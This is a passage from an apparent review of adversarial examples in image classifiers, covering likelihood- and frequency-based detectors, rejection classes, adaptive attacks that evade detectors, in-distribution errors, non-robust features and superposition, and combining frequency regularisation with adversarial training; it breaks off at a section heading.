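A PixelCNN was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and then used to score images adversarially perturbed to fool a ResNet, at a budget of 8/255. It typically gave the attacked images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than that of natural ones. Small differences per value can produce a gap this large, because the likelihood is a product of 3,072 factors, one for each color value in the image. If each value becomes only 0.01 bits less predictable on average, the likelihood falls by a factor of about 1.8 billion.

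To turn the likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the *N* training images. If *T* training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is

$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

An image that is less likely than 99% of the training set has a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-values of attacked images were distributed unevenly, especially for FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. The difference was smaller but still clear for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the network.

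Song and colleagues suggest that classifiers fail on adversarial examples mainly because these images lie in regions of low probability. One of their control experiments is evidence against this, because it shows that low probability is not enough to cause an error. Random noise of up to eight steps per colour value also moved images outside the training distribution, yet the ResNet still classified 87% of them correctly. When the BIM attack made changes of up to the same size, the ResNet classified 0% correctly.

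### Separate batch-normalisation statistics

Some evidence comes from the network's batch normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean over a batch of images and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on natural images and 1.4 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the layer subtracts 1.2 from each, so neither kind of image is centred at zero.

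Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, avoided this problem by giving adversarial images their own batch-normalisation layers during training, because they held that adversarial and natural images have different underlying distributions. The network doesn't use these extra layers at test time (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021). Their method, AdvProp, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.5 points on ImageNet-C.

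The gains are consistent with a difference between the distributions but don't measure it. The layers also normalise activations, not pixels, and as with CLIP's embeddings, unusual activations don't prove that the image itself is unusual.

### What happens as the budget shrinks?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Peter Lorenz, Dominik Straßel, Margret Keuper and Janis Keuper measured how detection of adversarial examples depends on the perturbation budget. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ordinary images and attacked it with AutoAttack at budgets from 8/255 down to 0.5/255.

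The detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, keeps the strength of each frequency, and passes the result to a simple classifier. A second version does the same with the network's feature maps. The approach builds on *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), which found no obvious traces of AutoAttack in the pixels but systematic changes in the frequencies.

The paper reports the share of attacked images that the detector missed, *m*, and a combined score called F1. It doesn't report the false-alarm rate *a*, the share of clean images that the detector flags, but *a* follows from the other two. If the test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then

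$$a=2(1-m)\Big(\frac{1}{F_1}-1\Big)-m.$$

The published figures are consistent with a test on 300 images of each kind. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of attacked images that the detector flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images that it flagged by mistake. All results are for the logistic-regression version of the detector, and the ImageNet images are 128 by 128 pixels.

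| Budget | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, feature maps | ImageNet, pixels | ImageNet, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93 / 10 | 98 / 2 | 81 / 29 | 100 / 1 |
| 4/255 | 84 / 18 | 93 / 11 | 58 / 35 | 98 / 3 |
| 2/255 | 68 / 29 | 86 / 20 | 56 / 47 | 94 / 9 |
| 1/255 | 56 / 37 | 70 / 31 | 46 / 45 | 85 / 21 |
| 0.5/255 | 53 / 47 | 59 / 43 | 47 / 47 | 75 / 38 |

The paper prints the CIFAR-10 pixel results at 0.5/255 in the wrong columns, so the values here follow the order that fits its other figures. With 300 images of each kind, a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

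At 8/255, the feature-map detector is nearly perfect, which is why Lorenz and colleagues consider attacks of this size unrealistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism but still treats AutoAttack as an important benchmark. At 1/255, this detector cannot identify attacked ImageNet images from their pixels. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did no better on them. On CIFAR-10, the random forest caught 74% of attacked images and logistic regression caught 56%, with about the same share of false alarms.

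At 1/255, the feature-map detector is much more reliable on groups of CIFAR-10 images than on single images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. But in a group of 100 images, it would flag about 70 if all were attacked and about 31 if all were clean, so it could easily tell the two groups apart. Adversarial and clean images therefore clearly differ in their activations overall, even though many single images could belong to either population.

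That doesn't prove that the images themselves are unusual. On ImageNet at 1/255, the detector works on feature maps but not on pixels, as we would expect if the network greatly amplified a tiny, otherwise unremarkable change.

The failure with pixels doesn't prove the opposite either, since this detector ignores where in the image each pattern occurs, and another detector might do better. For example, AutoAttack produces fractional colour values, which images from 8-bit files don't have. Checking for fractions would catch nearly every unrounded attack on CIFAR-10 at any budget, but would miss any attack rounded to whole values. Song and colleagues' attacks used whole values, so their results don't depend on this artefact.

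Lorenz and colleagues also conclude that gradient-based attacks are easier to detect in larger images, but their results for perturbations of 1/255 are mixed. The feature-map detector's F1 score rose from 50% at 32 by 32 pixels to 63% at 128 by 128 on photographs of faces, and fell from 88% to 83% on ImageNet.

The feature-map detector performed poorly on DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though both fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image. It flagged 54% of the DeepFool images and 53% of the Carlini-Wagner images, but also 45% of the clean images in each test. Both attacks try to change the image as little as possible, so the adversarial examples closest to natural images may also be the hardest to recognise. PixelCNN detected both attacks at 8/255, so they probably leave traces that the feature-map detector misses.

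None of these experiments used a network with a frequency or gradient penalty. Attacking a more robust network takes larger changes, which the table suggests are easier to detect, so its remaining adversarial examples might be easier to tell from natural images than those of an ordinary network. Detection would also depend on the frequencies of the changes, because attacks on networks with the frequency penalty use more low frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy.

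### Networks that can reject an image

An ordinary classifier has to assign every image to one of its classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. In *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) added a rejection class and trained it on natural images from other datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used 30,000 images from unrelated classes of CIFAR-100. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, who had trained a similar extra class on adversarial examples, Abbasi and Gagné used none.

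The network, a VGG-16, rejected 95.36% of unrelated images that were not in its training data. Abbasi and Gagné then tested it on adversarial examples made for a different network. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 in percent. Targeted FGSM perturbs an image toward the class to which the attacked network assigns the lowest probability.

| Network | Attack | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
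| Ordinary | FGSM | 52.40 | – | 47.60 |
| With rejection class | FGSM | 45.02 | 30.46 | 24.52 |
| Ordinary | Targeted FGSM | 64.58 | – | 35.42 |
| With rejection class | Targeted FGSM | 49.12 | 39.06 | 11.82 |

The rejection class roughly halved the errors under FGSM and cut them by two thirds under targeted FGSM. It also reduced the number of correct answers, including on clean images, where accuracy fell from 90.53% to 88.58%. On MNIST, where the unrelated images were printed letters, the network rejected 65.19% of the FGSM images and 95.92% of the targeted ones.

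A network that learns to recognise unrelated natural images also rejects some adversarial examples, which suggests that unrelated and adversarial images have something in common. But the overlap on CIFAR-10 is small, since the network rejected nearly all the unrelated images but well under half of the adversarial ones.

The results are also weak evidence of robustness. When Abbasi and Gagné attacked the CIFAR-10 network directly with two FGSM steps of 0.03 each (about 8/255), the attack succeeded on 49.28% of images, compared with 89.18% for the ordinary network. They note that more steps would raise the success rate. The experiments predate AutoAttack and include no strong attack with many steps.

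### Adversarial profiles

*Adversarial Profiles* (Rajabi and Bobba, 2020) found an even clearer gap between adversarial examples and unrelated images. Its method tests the input with perturbations and doesn't retrain the network. For each pair of classes *i* and *j*, it looks for a single perturbation δ*ᵢⱼ* that makes the network classify most images of class *i* as *j* but doesn't have this effect on images of other classes. The perturbations for class *i* make up that class's adversarial profile.

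Suppose an MNIST network labels a new image as a 0. The detector adds each perturbation from the profile of 0 to the image and checks whether the label changes as expected. Perturbations that are more specific to their class get more weight. The one that turns 0 into 8 worked on 93% of zeros and 10% of other digits, so its weight is 0.83. The one that turns 5 into 4 worked on 88.5% of fives but also on 71% of other digits, so its weight is 0.175.

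The method detected 92% of images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and 97% from SVHN and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. But it detected only 59% of DeepFool adversarial examples and 63–65% of those from three FGSM-type attacks. Each figure comes from 100 images, enough to establish a gap this large. Rajabi and Bobba don't report how many clean images the method rejected, so the detection rates alone don't show how useful it is.

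They attribute the gap to differences in the images' features. A photograph has no features of any digit, so the perturbations have unpredictable effects. An adversarial example made from a 3 that the network reads as a 0 has features of both digits, so the profile of 0 often works as it would on a real 0. To catch such images, the detector also tries the profiles of other classes, which tend to work on adversarial examples because their original features are weaker.

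The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because photographs differ greatly from handwritten digits. Still, the experiment shows that a detector that is good at spotting unrelated images can miss many adversarial examples.

### The images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues instead studied each class's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by making images from random noise, then used two measures to estimate how many dimensions the samples vary in.

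Their first measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If the variance in one of those ten directions is nine times as large as in each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.6.

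The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first has a median of 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. The closer the ratios are to 1, the higher the estimated dimension. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is extremely large.

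The earlier figures of about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 10 for natural images of a class are participation ratios. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy at 8/255, the ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes. For the most robust networks, it averaged about 250. The second measure was at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust ones. On ImageNet, the participation ratio for a standard ResNet-50 was above 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions.

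Salvatore and colleagues call this gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it causes adversarial examples, since a set that fills most of the image space should pass close to every image. In their experiments, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, which were further from both natural images and random noise.

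However, a high dimension doesn't guarantee that the set is close. A tiny ball has as many dimensions as the space around it but is far from most points. In the paper's simplified model, which treats the set as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the farthest that an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore doesn't explain why much smaller attacks succeed.

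The experiments show that a network's confidence is a poor test of whether an image is natural. Even for a string of random letters, the set of images that CLIP matched to the text had more than 135,000 dimensions. But this doesn't mean that every adversarially perturbed photograph is unnatural.

### When the attacker knows the detector

A detector that works on existing attacks may fail against an attacker who designs new ones to evade it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could bypass ten detection methods. The MMD test failed to distinguish their adversarial examples from natural images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stronger attacks defeat the approach, though these attacks take more computation.

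PixelCNN had the same problem. Song and colleagues also used it as a defence, slightly changing each image to raise its likelihood before classifying it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced this defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10% at a budget of 8/255. They also found misclassified images with higher PixelCNN likelihoods than natural images.

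Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning, proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a system labels every natural image correctly and, for any change of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. We can turn it into a classifier that never rejects a changed image:

1. Given an image *z*, search within a distance of ε/2 for any image that the system accepts.
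2. Return the label that the system gives to that image.

If *z* is within ε/2 of a natural image *x*, the search must succeed, because *x* itself is acceptable. Any image it finds is within ε of *x*, so its label must be correct. The new classifier therefore resists every change of up to ε/2. The search would take far too long to be a usable defence. But if a detector worked at 8/255, an equally accurate robust classifier would exist at 4/255. Claims of near-perfect detection therefore deserve as much suspicion as claims of near-perfect robustness.

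Neither argument shows that adversarial examples are in-distribution. Tramèr's proof concerns the worst case and assumes nothing about how probable the changed images are. Evading a detector shows only that an image passes that detector's test. For instance, in the earlier two-dimensional example, natural points of the positive class have *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ close to 0, and the classifier is sign(*x*₁ + 20*x*₂). Suppose a detector rejects any point with *x*₂ above 0.04 or below −0.04. An attacker can evade it and still fool the classifier by moving a positive point to *x*₂ = −0.04 and *x*₁ just under 0.8. No natural point has that value of *x*₁, so the undetected adversarial example is still out-of-distribution.

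Uesato and colleagues' result refutes the claim that adversarial examples always have a low likelihood under PixelCNN. It doesn't show that the high-likelihood ones are typical of natural data, because an image can have a high likelihood and still almost never occur.

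## Can adversarial examples lie inside the data distribution?

Some adversarial examples lie inside the data distribution. When researchers know exactly how a program generates their training images, they can search among the images it could have produced, and they find misclassified ones close to correctly classified ones. Standard attacks on pixel values usually produce images outside the distribution. The perturbation may still be a pattern that helps predict the label of ordinary images, but at a perturbation budget of 1/255, this seems true of only a minority of successful attacks.

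### Searching a renderer's settings

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so it is hard to check whether an adversarially perturbed photograph belongs to it. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided this problem by rendering their own images from 3D models of objects in 11 categories, with camera and lighting settings drawn at random from fixed ranges. Ten numbers describe the camera, and 11 describe each of up to four lights. They trained networks on about half a million of these images.

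The search starts from a correctly classified image and tries small random variations of its settings. Each round builds on the variations that came closest to causing an error. The settings stay within the permitted ranges, so the program that made the training set could have produced every image the search tries. The table gives the results, in percent, from a later version of the paper. The last two columns show how often the search found an error near a correctly classified image by changing only the camera or only the lights.

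| Network | Clean accuracy | Camera | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| Anti-aliased CNN | 82 | 45 | 40 |
| Shift-invariant CNN | 80 | 53 | 25 |
| ViT (transformer) | 58 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63 | 85 | 51 |

For the first ResNet-18, the average change was only 1.83% of the range of the camera settings, or 6.52% for the lights.

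These errors are on the data manifold, and their settings are not especially unlikely. But the success rates are weaker evidence of adversarial vulnerability than they seem. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of ordinary test images, and Madan and colleagues found its errors spread throughout the camera settings with no clear pattern, so it is not surprising that most correctly classified images have an error nearby. The camera search also tended to succeed less often against networks with higher clean accuracy.

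A small camera movement can also change pixel values a lot. If an object's edge moves by one pixel, the colour values there may change by dozens of 8-bit steps. An attack limited to 1/255, or one step per colour value, therefore probably can't produce most of these examples.

A simpler experiment in the same paper used much more accurate networks. Points in one class had *N* coordinates drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and points in the other had *N* coordinates drawn uniformly between 20 and 40. The networks classified over 99% of new points correctly, yet the search found an in-distribution error near almost every point unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough.

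The errors were close to the border between the classes, a region that random sampling rarely reaches. In 20 dimensions, a point from the first class has all its coordinates above 5 about once in a trillion draws. Such a point has the same density as any other point in its class, but a training set will almost never contain one.

Madan and colleagues also found errors near ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates new views of a scene. They describe the generated views as only approximately in-distribution, because nobody can verify that they belong to ImageNet's distribution.

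### Errors on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found in-distribution errors in a small ReLU network that had classified 20 million new points without a mistake. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network was trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point is on.

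They then attacked it with a version of PGD that puts the point back on its sphere after every step, so the point's true label doesn't change and it stays within the distribution. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average only 0.18 from the nearest misclassified point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and *d* the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In *n* dimensions, approximately,

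$$d\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The formula resembles the one that links adversarial examples to errors in Gaussian noise, but this one holds for any classifier. With *n* = 500 and an error rate of one in 10 million, *d* is at most about 0.23.

A second network shows how such errors arise. It classifies a point by comparing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

with 1, where the *z*ᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point along the sphere towards a direction whose coefficient is above 1. With unlimited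 training data, all the coefficients came out right and the adversarial examples disappeared, so errors of this kind are not inevitable.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that real images may behave differently. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary CNN with 0.7% test error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate doesn't require adversarial examples to be as close as they are. The perturbations also differ in scale. The 0.18 on the sphere is 18% of the point's length, while an attack at 1/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by less than 1% of its length.

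### Where ordinary attacks land

Although in-distribution errors exist, standard attacks may not find them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifts, scales, shears and rotates them. Because the program defines the data manifold, they could search it for the image nearest to each attacked image, keeping the font and letter fixed.

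They attacked CNNs with PGD at a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255. The nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found similar results for handwritten characters, using each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold.

Almost any random change to an image also leads off a manifold with so few dimensions, so the right angle is not very surprising. The experiment shows that the attack leaves the manifold, but not that leaving it causes the error.

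Stutz and colleagues also produced errors on the manifold, or on an approximation of it. For each class, they trained one network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and another to turn the list back into an image. Then they searched for small changes to the list that made the classifier fail. They used separate networks for each class to keep the true label the same. The resulting changes to the images were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually involved larger pixel changes.

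Adversarial images on the data manifold belong to the distribution, so Stutz and colleagues regard robustness to them as essentially the same as accuracy on new data. An ordinary attack can also move in the many directions that lead off the manifold, where it usually finds an error closer to the original image.

It is less certain whether attacks of size 1/255 move photographs off the data manifold. The budget in these experiments was about 77 times as large, and images of characters on a plain background are easy to move off the manifold. Some background pixels have the same value in every image, so any change to them has zero probability. Photographs contain camera noise, which can change a pixel's value by 1/255.

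### Non-robust features

An image can leave the distribution because of a perturbation that itself contains information about natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is a direct cause of adversarial vulnerability. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

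$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label in natural images, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. Natural training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can then reverse those patterns without visibly changing the image.

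To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly until a naturally trained network labels it a cat.
3. Put the changed image in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

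In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they gave every image in a class the same wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
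| Ordinary images | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Attacked, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because the visible content of the training images is paired with the wrong labels. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned only animal shapes would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations, which contain patterns that also help classify unmodified images.

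With random labels, small traces of robust features in the perturbations could contribute to the result. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an analysis that found a small effect. These traces can't explain the result with fixed wrong labels, because robust features mislead the network in that case.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another objection, that the new network merely copies the one that was attacked. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it copies the first network's features, that is what they claim happens.

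They also ran the experiment in reverse, making training images that mostly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. Natural training on these images produced some robustness. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, it kept 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

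According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone aren't enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the gap to natural training, which they say learned non-robust features again from the new images. Under either explanation, the resulting robustness isn't native, because making the images requires an adversarially trained network.

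### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

Not every adversarial example uses non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that are mere flaws in one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. The method uses a group of other networks trained in the same way as the target. In the form that Crawford and colleagues used, the attacker lowers the sum of two losses:

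$$L\big(f(x'),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)+L\big(\tilde f(x'),\,y_{\text{original}}\big),$$

where *f* is the attacked network and *f̃* is the average output of the others. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the original one. If all the networks had learned the same non-robust feature, reversing it would change all their answers. The attack therefore has to find something peculiar to its target.

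Training on these examples with their wrong labels teaches a network almost nothing about ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues measured 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 7.8% with fixed wrong labels, which is close to guessing. The examples are also fragile. After mild cropping, rotation and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the original label for 85.7% of them, whereas 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label under the same changes.

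Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make a naturally trained network vulnerable, not that they are the only cause.

### Familiar patterns in an unfamiliar image

An attacked image can be out-of-distribution even if its perturbation is a pattern that occurs in natural images. Suppose every CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat contains a faint pattern, half an 8-bit step in strength, spread over all 3,072 values, and every photograph of a dog contains the same pattern with the opposite sign. Each value also varies independently by about 10 steps, so nobody can see the pattern.

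By averaging over the whole image, a network can detect the pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs. The average varies by only 10/√3072, or about 0.18 steps, so the pattern alone identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. An attacker who changes every value by one step can turn the cat's pattern into a typical dog's pattern.

The changed pattern is now normal for a dog, and the rest of the image is normal for a cat, but the combination is extremely rare. Natural variation would give a cat a dog-like pattern that strong in only about one in 70 million photographs. If the attacker changes the pattern just enough to cross the decision boundary, the result is much less unusual, because about 0.3% of natural cat photographs already fall on the wrong side of it.

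Real non-robust features may be less separate from the features people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, predictive parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A perturbation could then add a faint trace of whiskers to an image of a dog, using a meaningful pattern from the natural distribution even though the resulting image falls outside it.

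### What small-budget attacks exploit

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks use features of the data and how often they exploit what they call adversarial bugs, flaws in a particular network. For each attacked ResNet-50, they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a real feature of the data, these networks should react to it too. The measure is

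$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}},$$

where *f̃* is the average output of the four networks and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor is the average distance between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means that they hardly notice the perturbation.

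They also tested networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which needs no adversarial examples and looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in percent, under a 100-step PGD attack that targets a particular wrong class. "Bugs" are successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

| Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Bugs, ordinary | Accuracy, SAM | Bugs, SAM |
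|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 27.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The share of successful attacks on the ordinary network that hardly affected the other networks fell from nearly two thirds at 1/255 to almost zero at 8/255. On SVHN, the share of bugs also fell, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255.

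The bugs still exist at larger budgets, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make any change allowed at 1/255. The falling percentages describe only the examples PGD finds. PGD found more bugs at 3/255 than at 1/255, about 36 per 100 test images compared with 18, because far more of its attacks succeeded. At 8/255 it almost always changed features instead, probably because the gradient points toward those changes.

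Changing the features took an average perturbation of 0.013 per value, or about 3.3/255. Most attacks at 1/255 are too small to do this. Non-robust features therefore explain attacks at 8/255 better than they explain attacks at 1/255, the budget researchers use to test native robustness.

A gain in native robustness at 1/255 may not mean that a network has learned more robust features. SAM raised accuracy at that budget by 12.6 points, but changing its features still took a perturbation of only about 0.013, the same as for the ordinary network. SAM apparently removed bugs without teaching the network more robust features, which would explain why it gained only 3.8 points at 3/255 and none at 5/255. Other native methods might do the same, and testing them at several budgets would help show whether they do.

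However, the measure may overcount bugs at small budgets. Suppose the attacked network is barely confident that an image shows a cat, while the other four are almost certain. A slight change to a real feature could flip the attacked network's answer and hardly move the others' probabilities. The attack would count as a bug even though it used a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of example probably form a continuum. A more direct test would be to train a new network on the relabelled 1/255 examples with low values. If it learned to classify ordinary images, the perturbations must have contained useful features.

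The accuracy figures also can't be compared with AutoAttack results, because forcing one particular wrong answer is harder than causing just any error. The study covers only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so it doesn't show what attacks at 1/255 exploit on ImageNet, where they nearly always succeed.

### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that attacks exploit the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

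The overlap causes interference. If feature *i* has the direction *f*ᵢ and is active with strength *a*ᵢ, it also makes feature *j* appear active by

$$a_i\,\langle f_i,f_j\rangle.$$

Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. A natural image that activates three of them with strength 0.1 adds 0.03 to "cat", and the network can learn to ignore such small amounts. An attacker who activates all 50 at the same strength adds 0.5. The same effect can occur at every layer. On this account, too, adversarial images combine familiar features in a way that natural images don't.

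Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when features are rarely active. Across 30 networks with different levels of feature activity, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but many of the resulting networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter as well as their number.

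Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real CNN, so the ImageNet experiments used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s better than those of a naturally trained one, and reconstruction improved as the networks became more robust. This is what we would expect if robust networks use less superposition.

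In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The increase under PGD fits the theory, but it could also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations needs many features to describe unusual ones, whatever made them unusual.

The theory would account for several other observations. Independently trained networks would share adversarial examples if the same features overlap in each. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment would work because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy because a network with less overlap can represent fewer features.

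It also predicts that reducing superposition in an ordinary CNN would make it more robust without adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in a real network. They showed only that adversarial training changes their indirect measure of superposition, which does not establish that superposition makes real CNNs vulnerable.

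## What does adversarial training add to a natively robust CNN?

Adversarial training lets a natively robust CNN withstand much larger perturbations, but it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. Native methods add much less to adversarial training. In the available experiments, they raise accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack by about three points at most, except where they prevent the training from failing altogether. Lukasik and colleagues expect native robustness and adversarial training to be complementary, and they tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

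### Frequency regularisation with FGSM training

For CIFAR-10, they trained three networks on FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, with and without their penalty on high frequencies in the early filters. They kept the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives means over five runs, in percent. The results for the penalised networks include signal decomposition.

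| Network | Version | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Plain | 73.73 | 46.14 | 36.09 | 66.99 |
| ResNet-20 | Penalty | 73.01 | 46.34 | 36.47 | 66.73 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain | 81.70 | 52.77 | 0.00 | 74.06 |
| ResNet-9 | Penalty | 82.56 | 51.80 | 40.14 | 75.40 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Plain | 63.00 | 42.49 | 34.04 | 57.35 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Penalty | 68.89 | 45.57 | 36.76 | 63.07 |

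The penalty raised the naturally trained ResNet-20's AutoAttack score at 1/255 by more than 18 points. After adversarial training, the penalty adds 0.38 points at 8/255. With weight decomposition, the score is 35.64%, slightly below the plain network's, although the paper says all runs improved.

One possible reason is that adversarial training already shifts the early filters towards low frequencies, which leaves little for the penalty to change. But Lukasik and colleagues also observed that shift in EfficientNet-B0, where the penalty still added 2.7 points under AutoAttack and almost six on clean images. The EfficientNet-B0 result is therefore the best evidence in this experiment that the two methods complement each other.

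### Catastrophic overfitting

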